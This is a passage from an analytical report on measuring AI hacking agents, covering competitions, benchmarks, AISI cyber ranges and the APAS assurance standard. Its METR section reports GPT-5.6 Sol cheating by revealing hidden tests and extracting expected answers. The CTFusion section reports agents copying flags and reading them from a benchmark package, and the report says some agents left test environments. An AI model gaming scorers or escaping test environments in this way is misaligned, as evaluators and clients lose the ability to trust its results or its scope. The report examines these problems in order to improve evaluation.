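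The second place needs some qualification, because Tang and colleagues picked the best of 12 combinations after the event, whereas each human team had one result. Most of the people in the study were undergraduates, and 17 of the 41 had never played in such a competition before. The scaffold mattered a lot with strong models, but with weaker ones all four did similarly badly. Agents and people also often found different puzzles hard, so an agent and a person with the same score may not have the same abilities.

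### Codegate and DEF CON

The opposition was much stronger at Codegate 2026 in Seoul, which drew more than 3,300 entrants from 88 countries (The Korea Times, 2026). An AI entrant took part in the final for the first time and came 18th in the general division, according to the Korean news site Newsway (유, 2026). The final was a 24-hour jeopardy event held on site, according to the competition listing site CTFtime.

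The AI entrant came 18th. If the general division had 20 finalists in 2026, as it did in 2025, only two teams did worse. But finalists normally have to get through a qualifying round, and if the AI did too, it had already outscored most of the field. According to the article's subheading, the winners succeeded by combining several AI models, so the AI entrant probably lost to people who were using AI themselves.

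The most prestigious competition takes place every August at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas. 이 reports in *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록* that in 2026 the organisers restricted AI-only solving in the online qualifying round and penalised it in the scoring, but allowed any use of AI in the final. Twelve of the 686 teams reached the final, which combined the attack-and-defence and king-of-the-hill formats.

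Blue Water, an alliance of six hacking teams, won with 578,103 points, ahead of 0x4b52 with 454,797 and SuperDiceCodeLovers with 425,686, according to Georgia Tech. Nobody has published how much of the teams' work was done by agents. The result shows that elite teams can still finish far apart when all of them are allowed to use AI, but it doesn't show how an agent would have done alone.

Two smaller contests at the same conference come closer to testing agents. In AI Village's *HalCTF*, the agents had to solve the puzzles on their own once a run began, and they all used a central model service, so the ranking mostly tests how well each team built its scaffold. *SK쉴더스 EQST, 데프콘 AI CTF서 5위* (정) reports that about 200 teams took part. In the car-hacking competition, the security company AUTOCRYPT (2026) says that it beat 83 teams by having its researchers direct several agents at once, and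 that it solved every challenge in 25 of the 50 hours. These claims come from a press release, and the company plans to use the same approach in services for its customers.

### Repaired flaws and accepted reports

Some contests reward work that is more like a security engineer's. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the US defence research agency DARPA asked seven teams to build systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. The organisers inserted flaws into real open-source software, and the systems had to search 54 million lines of code for them. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that in the August 2025 final, the systems together found 54 of the 63 inserted flaws (86%) and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the software.

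DARPA first announced 70 inserted flaws, which meant the systems had found 77% and repaired 61% of them. It later corrected the total to 63. The corrected page describes the 43 repairs as 68% of the vulnerabilities "identified", but 68% is their share of all 63 flaws. They are about 80% of the 54 that the systems found.

The 86% is also the share of inserted flaws that at least one of the seven systems found, so a client who used only one system should expect a lower rate. It covers only inserted flaws because nobody knows how many real ones the systems missed.

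DARPA's average cost of $152 is per task, not per vulnerability found. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task could be a demonstration of a flaw, a repair, an assessment of a bug report or a bundle of these. The teams spent about $359,000 in all, or roughly $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws they found. That total covers seven systems searching the same code, so a single user would probably pay between $152 and $5,000 per flaw.

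Unlike flag-based scoring, the final's scoring rewarded fast repairs and accurate submissions, so a system couldn't win by reporting everything that looked suspicious. But the systems had the source code and didn't need to break into a live network, so the final tested only part of what a penetration tester does.

In June 2025 the company XBOW announced that its agent had reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws in their systems, often for a reward. Hackers gain reputation points when a company accepts their reports and can lose points for invalid ones. A high ranking is stronger evidence of practical value than a captured flag, because the flaws are in real systems and the companies that receive the reports judge them. But XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submitting them, so the ranking reflects their judgement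 as well as the agent's. The ranking also adds up points across many companies, which favours anyone who can test many targets, so a high place doesn't show that the agent searched any one target thoroughly.

### The dispute over open competitions

Some players think that AI has ruined open competitions as a measure of human skill. In *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), a player who competed in an international top-ten team until the end of 2025 argues that this happened with Claude Opus 4.5, which could solve almost every medium-difficulty puzzle. A team could start one agent per puzzle, wait an hour and then work on whatever was left. On this view, the scoreboard now mostly measures how well a team runs its agents and how much it can spend on them. The player compares this to a chess tournament in which everyone may use a chess engine.

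The player accepts that agents still can't solve everything at events like DEF CON, but points out that teams reach the hardest finals through easier qualifying rounds. If agents can solve the qualifiers, skilled people may never reach the puzzles that would show their skill.

Debono largely agrees, and thinks the jeopardy format is at fault. A puzzle is either solved or unsolved, so when AI can solve nearly all of them, the top teams finish close together and the remaining gaps reflect luck or spending. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues want to replace jeopardy with attack-and-defence, but Debono doubts that this is enough. Attack-and-defence requires larger teams and often rewards preparation and tricks with the rules more than finding flaws, and AI can speed these up too. He would prefer puzzles that measure how much a team can do with a weakness. In one he wrote, teams took apart a shooting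 game and built bots to beat each other at it. OtterSec is offering $100,000 to organisers who try out such ideas.

Other players are much less worried. *CTFs and AI*, cryptax's post about feedback from the competition Ph0wn 2026, reports that 80% of respondents were happy with AI or simply wanted to adapt to it. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because people can enjoy a competition and learn from it even if the ranking is no longer a good measure of their skill.

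Organisers have begun to separate human and AI play. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* forbids all generative AI, including code completion, because models are "too good" at the puzzles. A ban is almost impossible to enforce online, but LakeCTF holds its final in person, with ten teams at the Swiss university EPFL. UMassCTF's *"Old Fashioned" Division* describes a milder response to autonomous agents, a separate division in 2026.

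The critics seem right about open online events, where rankings now measure a mixture of people, models and money, and no one can work out the share of each from the scoreboard. They are less convincing if they mean that human skill no longer matters, since NeuroGrid's best human team beat every AI-assisted team, and the gap between the two groups narrowed sharply towards the top. But those results date from November 2025, and models have improved a lot since then.

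This also makes it harder to judge agents. Anthropic says it enters Claude in competitions partly because they provide "meaningful baselines", which let it compare the model directly with people. If many of those people are running agents, beating them no longer shows that a model is better than a human. Even STRIATUM-CTF's win over student teams in November 2025 is hard to interpret without knowing what tools the students used. An event with an enforced ban would provide a better baseline if the organisers ran the agent separately on the same puzzles.

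### What a flag leaves unmeasured

Capturing a flag does not show whether the agent stayed within its scope. Competitions have rules about this. EverSec's *Competition Rules*, for example, forbid attacks on the conference network or other people's devices. But teams get no credit for obeying such rules and can break them without penalty unless an organiser notices. This matters more when nobody is watching the agent closely. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*, a white paper on the misuse of AI in competitions, describes several cases in which participants appear to have run systems "whose actions they could not fully supervise or predict".

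False reports also carry little penalty in a typical jeopardy contest. The scoreboard rejects a wrong flag and the team tries again, so an agent could submit several invented flags for every real one and still win. Retries have limits, though, and the rules of Codegate's qualifying round, as listed by CTFtime, forbid guessing flags by brute force.

Codegate and EverSec both forbid teams to disrupt services, but an agent that accidentally crashes a practice server after taking its flag normally keeps the points. Attack-and-defence competitions are somewhat better in this respect, because a team loses points if its own service goes down. This gives its agent a reason to make repairs carefully, but much less reason to be careful with other people's machines, which are what a penetration tester works on.

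Competition results are weakest as evidence of coverage, the share of a system's flaws that an agent finds. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) contrasts a competition puzzle, which has a single target and usually an intended path to it, with a penetration test, where the tester searches a vast system for the many parts that may be broken. An agent can stop once it finds a flag, even if it has looked at only one page of a hundred-page website. Solving 19 of 20 puzzles therefore shows that an agent can find one way in when it knows one exists, but not how much else it would miss.

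## What benchmarks and cyber ranges measure

In a benchmark, unlike an open competition, researchers set the conditions and can run an agent on the same tasks as often as they like. This makes comparisons fairer, but the score depends heavily on the conditions they choose.

### How researchers set up a run

Researchers first pick a set of tasks, such as a simulated company network or the puzzles in Cybench. They connect the model to a scaffold (on Cybench, ARTEMIS did no better than a simpler one). They also set a budget, which limits steps, time, tokens or money, and decide how many attempts the agent gets at each task. Finally, they need a *scorer*, usually a program, that checks whether an attempt succeeded, for example by comparing a flag with the right answer or testing whether the agent controls the target.

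Each of these choices can change the same model's score. If an agent needs 60 steps to break into a server but is allowed only 40, it scores zero, the same as an agent that never found the server. Scores also depend on the type of task. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) cites CAIBench, a benchmark on which models scored about 70% in tests of security knowledge but 20% to 40% in multi-step scenarios.

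A better model can also make a new scaffold look good. Dhakal (2026) found in *Baselines Before Architecture* that newer models do substantially better in an unchanged scaffold, and asked researchers to test the same model in a plain agent before crediting their own design for the results.

### One success in ten attempts

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of breaking into a particular server each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is

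1 − (1 − 0.3)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.028 ≈ 0.97

An agent that solves a task in 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Researchers call the higher figure "pass@10". It is higher because the agent gets more attempts, although its ability is unchanged. The chance that all ten attempts succeed is about six in a million.

The 97% is the relevant figure for a defender, because an intruder can keep trying and needs to get in only once. The risk is lower if the defender notices the early failures and blocks the intruder. The 30% is more relevant to a client who buys a single test, because one run will probably miss the way in. The client could pay for ten runs, but the ten reports may disagree, and there would be no scorer to identify the right one.

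The calculation works for one server, but not necessarily for a benchmark average. An agent that always solves three tasks out of ten and never solves the other seven also averages 30%, and it will still have solved only 30% of the tasks after ten attempts at each. A reader needs the results for each task to tell these cases apart.

Researchers rarely repeat a test often enough to show how much an agent's results vary, but Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran each of four older models 100 times against the same practice server. A run counted as a full success if the agent exploited all three of the server's vulnerable services. The last two columns of the table apply the calculation above to Erdem's results.

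| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | Chance of at least one in ten | Chance of ten in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | over 99.9% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | over 99.9% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 94% | under 0.001% |

With ten attempts, the weakest of the four models looks almost as dangerous as the strongest. None of them would give a client the same result every time. GPT-4o-mini used 98 different strategies in 100 runs, so a second test with the same system would probably take a different route from the first.

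The models also failed for different reasons. GPT-4o-mini ran out of its 25 steps in 23 runs, which a larger budget might fix. The qwen model ended 52 runs early, typically after exploiting one or two services, so more steps wouldn't help. Claude's 39 failures occurred because Anthropic's overloaded servers cut those runs short. Erdem at first mistook these failures for safety refusals but corrected the error after checking the full logs. Leaving out the interrupted runs would raise Claude's score from 61% to 100%.

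Erdem, an independent researcher, gave the models a lot of help. The prompt listed the attack phases and the tools to use, and the scaffold pushed a model to continue when it got stuck. Claude also ran with a different randomness setting from the others by mistake. The results are therefore better evidence that a few runs can mislead than of which model is best.

### Leaked solutions and live competitions

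An agent can also do well because someone has already published the answer. Many benchmarks reuse puzzles from old competitions, and players post their solutions online as "write-ups". A write-up may be in the model's training data, or the agent may find one during the test.

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) avoids this problem by testing agents on competitions still in progress. The system enters all the agents under a single team account so that they don't crowd the scoreboard. A program between the agents and the competition keeps a separate record for each agent, so a puzzle solved by one agent still appears unsolved to the others. The program forwards only the first correct flag for each puzzle to the competition.

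Three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) were tested in two scaffolds at five competitions in 2025. Each agent had three attempts per puzzle, with a limit of about $3 per attempt, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. On average, the agents solved 6.3% of the live puzzles, compared with 14.4% of 180 puzzles from NYU CTF Bench, a fixed collection from 2017 to 2023.

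Leaked solutions may explain part of this gap, but the live puzzles may also have been harder. CTFtime ratings suggest similar difficulty overall, but they cover whole competitions rather than individual puzzles. Lee and colleagues say they can't separate the two causes.

Two further experiments make leakage more plausible. In one, giving a scaffold a web search tool raised its success rate on the old puzzles from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 cases classed as cheating: in 63 the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in 8 it used a write-up. One agent installed the benchmark's own software package and read the flag from it. In the other experiment, two of the models were told not to use prior knowledge of the puzzle, and the success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. This is weaker evidence, because the instruction ruled out "any pre-trained knowledge", and a model that took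 it literally would also have stopped using ordinary hacking knowledge.

Whether a web search is cheating depends on what the test is for. A penetration tester who finds a published exploit and uses it has done the job well, but the same search invalidates the result of a benchmark meant to show whether the agent can work out an attack for itself.

Live puzzles don't stay new. Lee and colleagues couldn't repeat the runs often enough to calculate reliable margins of error, and next year's models may train on write-ups of the same puzzles. Old benchmarks may still be useful for ranking models, because the three models came in the same order on both sets. But old benchmarks need maintenance. In NYU CTF Bench, 26 of the 210 puzzles had faults such as missing files, so an agent could lose credit on them even if it had the skill being tested.

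### 300 servers with 30 flaws

Tech Times reported in June 2026 that AI agents had achieved success rates of up to 69.3% against 300 servers, a figure from *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted a more realistic test than finding hidden flags, so they checked whether the agent had gained a working command line on the target.

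The researchers, from Fudan University and other institutions, chose 30 publicly known flaws in open-source software that allow an attacker to run commands on a server remotely. They built ten servers for each flaw. Five of the ten also ran one service with no known flaw, and the other five ran three such services. The agent received only the server's address, a simple scaffold and some standard security tools, and had to stop after 40 steps or 40 minutes.

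The 300 servers therefore contain only 30 different flaws, each on ten servers. An agent that can exploit a flaw on one server can probably exploit it on most of the other nine, so the results are less informative than 300 independent tests would be. The published confidence intervals match a calculation that treats the 150 servers in each group as independent, so the intervals are too narrow.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the best result, 69.3% on the servers with one extra service, and scored 68.7% on those with three. Claude Opus 4.5 came close, at 68% and 66%, while Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, came last with 12% and 10.7%. The number of extra services made little difference, perhaps because even three is very few compared with a real network. Among the models with scores on LiveBench, a test of general ability, those with higher scores tended to break into more servers (correlations of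 0.89 and 0.83). None of the 19 models came out after December 2025, so the top score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

Each agent had three attempts at every server, and one success was enough. Gemini broke into 69.3% of the servers on this measure. Luo and colleagues don't give its success rate per attempt, but it must be between about 23%, if only one attempt succeeded on each of those servers, and 69%, if all three did. A client planning to run the agent once would want to know the per-attempt rate.

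One of the tools was a large catalogue of ready-made exploits. Gemini used it to exploit a flaw that became public only after the model's training data ended. Luo and colleagues correctly describe such flaws as previously unseen by the model, but the agent only had to match the server's software to the right catalogue entry. Human testers do this too, and it is a useful skill, but it is much less impressive than discovering a new flaw.

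Every test server had a serious flaw and no defenders were watching, so, as Tech Times notes, the 69.3% figure doesn't measure how often agents could break into real servers. Because none of the servers was secure, the study also can't show whether an agent would correctly report that it had found no way in. It didn't test whether an agent could move from the first machine to the rest of a network.

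### A 32-step attack on a company network

Cyber ranges can test these longer attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step range, in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The three complete runs account for 96 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, a little over halfway.

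A later version of the same model finished 6 runs out of 10, twice as many as the earlier version. Ten runs are too few to be sure that its ability improved, since chance alone could easily produce a difference of this size (p = 0.37 on Fisher's exact test). AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, provides some further evidence of improvement, as the later version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts and the April version never had.

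Cooling Tower also shows why it matters where an agent fails. The range tests attacks on industrial equipment, but in the April result the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections. The result therefore revealed very little about the model's skill with industrial systems.

Each run had a limit of 100 million tokens, and the models were still making progress when they reached it, so the scores underestimate what the models could do with more tokens.

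In other respects the range was too easy. It had no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so a noisy agent could score as well as a careful one. This doesn't matter much for an ordinary penetration test, where the client knows about the attack, but the result is weak evidence of how an agent would perform in a red-team exercise, which also tests the defenders. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but doesn't claim that it could successfully attack a well-defended one.

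### How quickly the tasks are getting longer

AISI tracks progress over time with a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. These tasks are short exercises in a self-contained set-up, separate from the ranges.

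In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024. At the first rate the horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year, and at the second nearly sixfold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat both trends. AISI doesn't know whether this is a new trend or a single jump.

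The February estimate doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out any single one gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI had few human timings for them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so they can no longer measure its limit.

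In these tests, AISI used a simple scaffold and allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget on its ranges. These restrictions keep old and new results comparable, and without the token limit the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But the restrictions also mean that the horizons understate what the models can do. The horizons may understate the speed of progress too, because AISI finds that recent models benefit more than older ones from extra tokens.

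### Zero Energy and the newest models

AISI also built a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research, with endpoint protection (software that watches for attacks on each machine) and a dedicated workstation for administrators. AISI did not plant a route into the network. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

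AISI published the results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* on 1 December 2026. The agents had to recover a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password for the research part of the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs.

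| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, and AISI left it out of the score. Since both Astra models succeeded in every scored run, the range can distinguish them only by speed and cost. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, but that was the fastest of its 12 runs, and the median run took about three times as long.

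How the agents succeeded may matter more than the score. They formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". This reasonably describes the models' ability, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the results. But the results don't establish a minimum for what would happen to a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was there to respond to the attack. A Windows feature that helps protect passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. An error in the router's set-up also let the agents reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so the runs didn't test whether they could have got in from outside.

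Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The most plausible conclusion is that a network no security team monitors is now at serious risk from an intruder who already has a foothold in it and can use such a model without its safeguards.

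A test on real software gave a similar result. The security company Irregular ran GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, its own set of challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several zero-days, flaws previously unknown to the software's makers, that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. This kind of test largely avoids the problem of leaked answers, because a model can't have memorised solutions that were never published. Irregular has withheld the technical details because some of the flaws may still be present in systems people use, so outsiders can't yet check the claim.

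### What cheating does to a score

A scorer that checks only the result may reward an agent for gaming the test instead of doing the task. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, ran into this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. These weren't hacking tasks, but any benchmark with an automatic scorer can have the same problem.

METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to judge the final answer. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any public model it had tested in the same scaffold.

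METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways. It defines this horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which differs from AISI's definition.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

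METR normally counts cheating as failure. This can underestimate a model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to complete the task honestly. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

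The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, entirely because of a decision about scoring. If horizons double about every four months, this gap equals about a year and a half of progress. A reader who sees only one of the figures could not tell how much the scoring decision affected it.

Deciding whether to count a run in which the agent cheated is even harder in a hacking test, because breaking into the scorer is itself a hack. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be has some reason to count it, but a client has good reason not to, since an agent that ignores the rules of a test may also ignore the scope of a job. Some agents have even left the test environment. A useful report would therefore give the score with and without those runs counted as successes, along with how often the agent cheated. METR believes that the wording of the prompt and the task can affect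 that frequency, so a rate measured in one test may not hold in another.

METR's independence has limits. OpenAI gave it access to the model under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

### What the logs add

Two agents with the same score can fail in very different ways, and only a record of their actions will show this. *BSides 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports on research from that year's BSides security event, which found that agents' behaviour reveals more than their benchmark scores. The most detailed evidence comes from Peng and colleagues' comparison of testing frameworks, for which more than 15 researchers spent four months reading over 1,500 logs.

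On tasks that required an agent to exploit a publicly known flaw, the agent identified the right flaw but couldn't produce a working attack in about 57% of runs. A scorer gives these runs zero, the same as runs that made no progress. They are still more useful to a client, who can investigate the flaw even without an exploit. Judging by the logs, one possible remedy is to give the agent tested exploits for known flaws.

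Attacks that combine several flaws failed for another reason. In 83% of these runs, the agent either didn't find all the flaws it needed or found them but couldn't combine them. Peng and colleagues recommend a better record of what the agent has discovered, since a library of exploits wouldn't help an agent that has lost track of the flaws it needs to combine.

Log reviews can also show why a feature meant to help an agent makes it worse. Six of the frameworks had a knowledge base of security information that the agent could search. When Peng and colleagues removed it, three of the six improved significantly. Cruiser gained 15 points and LuaN1aoAgent gained 7. The logs showed that agents had often retrieved information that didn't match the target, then used it to pursue the wrong line of attack. Knowledge bases did help when they held tested exploits for specific known flaws.

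## How a finding, or the absence of findings, is proved

Unlike a benchmark, a client's network has no answer key, so someone has to establish whether the weaknesses an agent reports exist and, if it reports none, how thoroughly it searched. The most detailed rules for both tasks are in the *Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard (APAS)* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security research and guidance. No system can yet obtain an APAS certificate, but the standard's definitions are useful without one.

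### From anomaly to confirmed finding

An agent testing an online shop through a test customer's account might request an invoice and get an odd response. In APAS terms, this is an *observation*, an anomaly that nobody has validated yet. The evidence for it is classed as a signal (EV1), the lowest of four classes.

The agent then opens an invoice that belongs to a second test customer. It now has a *validated finding*, supported by EV2. The system has demonstrated the weakness, but all the evidence may come from the system itself. "Validated" is an unfortunate word because a client could easily take it to mean that somebody else has checked the finding.

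The finding becomes *confirmed* when an independent evaluator reproduces the weakness without relying on the agent's account. This produces EV3, which must come from direct observation of the target, such as the shop's responses or a change on its server. EV4 supports the claimed impact. Here it might show that the invoices contain bank details and that any customer can open other customers' invoices. Only confirmed findings can support the higher claims in APAS.

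A finding can also be *unsupported*. It is a false positive if the weakness doesn't exist or nobody could exploit it. It is an over-severity finding if the weakness exists but the report materially exaggerates its impact, for instance by saying that customers can take over each other's accounts when they can only read invoices. If an agent reports 20 findings, of which 2 are false positives and 3 are exaggerated, its unsupported-finding rate is 5/20, or 25%. The vendor must also report the two kinds separately. This helps the client because false positives waste its engineers' time, while exaggerated findings may lead them to fix weaknesses in the wrong order.

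The rules for proving a flaw's impact are looser than those for proving that it exists. For findings rated high or critical, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends, but does not require, EV4 or a rationale approved by the evaluator. An evaluator might therefore confirm that a flaw rated critical exists without anyone having demonstrated that severity.

To report a chain of flaws as a *confirmed attack path*, the evaluator must confirm every step and then reproduce the whole path, because steps that work separately may not work in sequence. For example, a password obtained in the first step might expire before the third. EV4 is required if the path's claimed impact is greater than that of any single step.

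Some flaws are too dangerous to reproduce, or can be triggered only once. For these, APAS allows the evaluator to confirm the finding from evidence captured the first time. Something other than the agent must have helped collect that evidence, and the record must show who has held it since and why the attack can't safely be repeated. The report must label the result a "single-capture confirmation". This exception is sensible because repeating the attack could crash a client's server again.

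### Why agents can't confirm each other's findings

Many systems have a second agent check the first one's findings, as the triage module in ARTEMIS does. The Cloud Security Alliance does not accept this as independent confirmation, even if the checking agent uses a different model and starts with an empty history.

Suppose three checking agents each approve 20% of false findings. If their errors were independent, all three would approve only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of false findings. But they usually read the same record of what happened, and a record misleading enough to fool one may well fool all three, so the true figure could be as high as 20%. A unanimous vote doesn't show which case applies, and it adds no new information about the target unless at least one agent checks the target itself.

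A checking agent that resends the request and reads the new response makes an observation, which APAS counts as evidence. For the higher claims, APAS requires the observation to come through a route that the tested system doesn't solely control, such as a recording of the network traffic.

Repeating a request can reproduce a false finding. ARTEMIS wrongly reported that a default password worked, and anyone who repeated its request would have got the same success code. A tester can catch this error by sending a password that is certainly wrong. If the server returns the same code, the code is no evidence of a login.

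APAS builds this kind of control into its *reproduction procedure*, a fixed list of steps and expected results that a competent outsider could follow without access to the AI system. The procedure must include the result that a secure system would give under the same conditions, or explain why nobody could obtain it. The steps must give the same result each time unless the flaw is intermittent, in which case the procedure must include how many attempts the tester made and how many succeeded.

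To prove an access control flaw, the evaluator needs two observations. In the shop example, the request should succeed for a customer who has no right to the invoice, and the shop should refuse the same request from another account. Without the refusal, the shop might be showing invoices to everybody on purpose. The clause is badly worded, though, because it requires a refusal for an "authorized control principal", which literally means someone who is allowed to see the invoice. The drafters probably meant an account that the client had legitimately set up for the test.

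The Hacker News' *The Harness Is the Hard Part of Agentic Pentesting* (2026) describes Pentera Apps, a commercial product that generates replayable exploit scripts. Such a script could serve as a reproduction procedure if it includes a control and runs without the product. But the finding remains unconfirmed until someone runs the script outside the vendor's system and checks the result.

### Coverage depends on who made the list

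Suppose an agent testing a web application lists 60 endpoints (the addresses at which the application accepts requests) and tests 54 of them. Its coverage appears to be 54/60, or 90%. If the client then produces an inventory of 120 endpoints that includes all 54, the agent's coverage is 54/120, or 45%.

Poor reconnaissance can also raise the first figure. If the agent had found only the 54 endpoints it tested, it could have claimed 100%. APAS therefore requires an independent baseline for its higher claims, and anything on the baseline that the agent didn't test counts as "materially untested" unless there is another explanation. The vendor must disclose discrepancies in both directions, because the agent may also find endpoints that the client had forgotten.

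There are three strengths of baseline, in order of independence. The last column gives the likely weakness of each.

| Strength | Source of the list | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| BS-1, asserted | The client's own inventory or scope list | Systems the client has forgotten |
| BS-2, directed | A search that the evaluator specifies or extends beyond what the agent found | Systems the evaluator didn't think to look for |
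| BS-3, instrumented | A separate discovery tool that doesn't share the agent's way of searching | Systems the tool can't reach, such as pages behind a login |

The higher claims need at least BS-2, so the client's inventory of 120 endpoints wouldn't be enough on its own. If the evaluator's search found another 15, coverage would fall to 54/135, or 40%. A vendor can combine sources, but if only the client's list covers some important part of the network, the whole baseline counts as BS-1. The ranking measures independence, not completeness, so a BS-3 tool could easily produce a shorter list than a well-organised client.

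The percentage also depends on what the tester counts. If the application has three kinds of user and the agent logged in as only one, it tested 54 of 360 combinations of endpoint and user, or 15%. It may also have sent a single request to some endpoints and tested others for hours. The Cloud Security Alliance's standard, APAS, requires vendors to state how deeply they tested each area, including whether the agent logged in, tried multi-step processes, and tested the boundaries between users. It also forbids any coverage percentage until a companion document defines the unit of measurement. That document wasn't published with the standard, so a vendor following APAS couldn't yet publish any coverage percentage, including the 45%.

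Hillier makes a stricter proposal in an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit for discussion as a possible internet standard. A tester would have to give a reason, chosen from a fixed set, for each unit it did not examine. In the example, where the tester examined 54 of 120 units, the report would need 66 separate entries instead of a single total marked "untested". Hillier points out that configuration checks and vulnerability scans already measure coverage against a declared total. This is harder in penetration testing because nobody can list every process or combination of flaws in advance.

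### Why a quiet report proves little

A report with no findings may mean the system is secure. It may also mean that a firewall blocked the agent, that it spent its time on decoys, or that it dropped a promising lead after three failures, as PentestGPT v2 did on the one machine it failed to capture.

How much a report with no findings proves depends on how often the tester finds flaws that exist. Suppose half of 200 clients have one serious flaw, and an agent finds it 30% of the time and never reports a flaw that isn't there. It would report the flaw to 30 clients and find nothing for the other 170, of whom 70 would have the flaw. A report with no findings would therefore lower a client's chance of having the flaw only from 50% to 41%. If the agent found the flaw 90% of the time, 10 of the 110 clients with no findings would have it, or 9%.

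A report with no findings looks the same to the client whether the test was thorough or shallow. Bureau Veritas, which sells penetration tests, compares both human and AI testing to what economists call a "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. A vendor whose agent does a shallow test saves money, and its reports still look reassuring.

Under APAS, a report with no confirmed findings must include a *negative-result statement* that describes the user roles, processes and boundaries the agent tested, the areas left untested, anything that limited the test, and the evidence for all of this. Claims of higher assurance must also refer to the independent baseline. A report with only low-severity findings must meet the same requirements if the vendor claims a high level of assurance. If an agent recorded no attempt to manipulate it, this alone doesn't count as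 evidence that nobody tried, since a successful prompt injection might go unrecorded.

These statements help a reader spot a shallow test. But to do the calculation above, the client would need to know how often this agent finds such flaws in similar systems, which the statements don't show.

### When two runs disagree

Two runs of the same agent against the same system may produce different findings. One measure of this is the Jaccard index, the number of findings that both runs share divided by the number that appear in either:

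J = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

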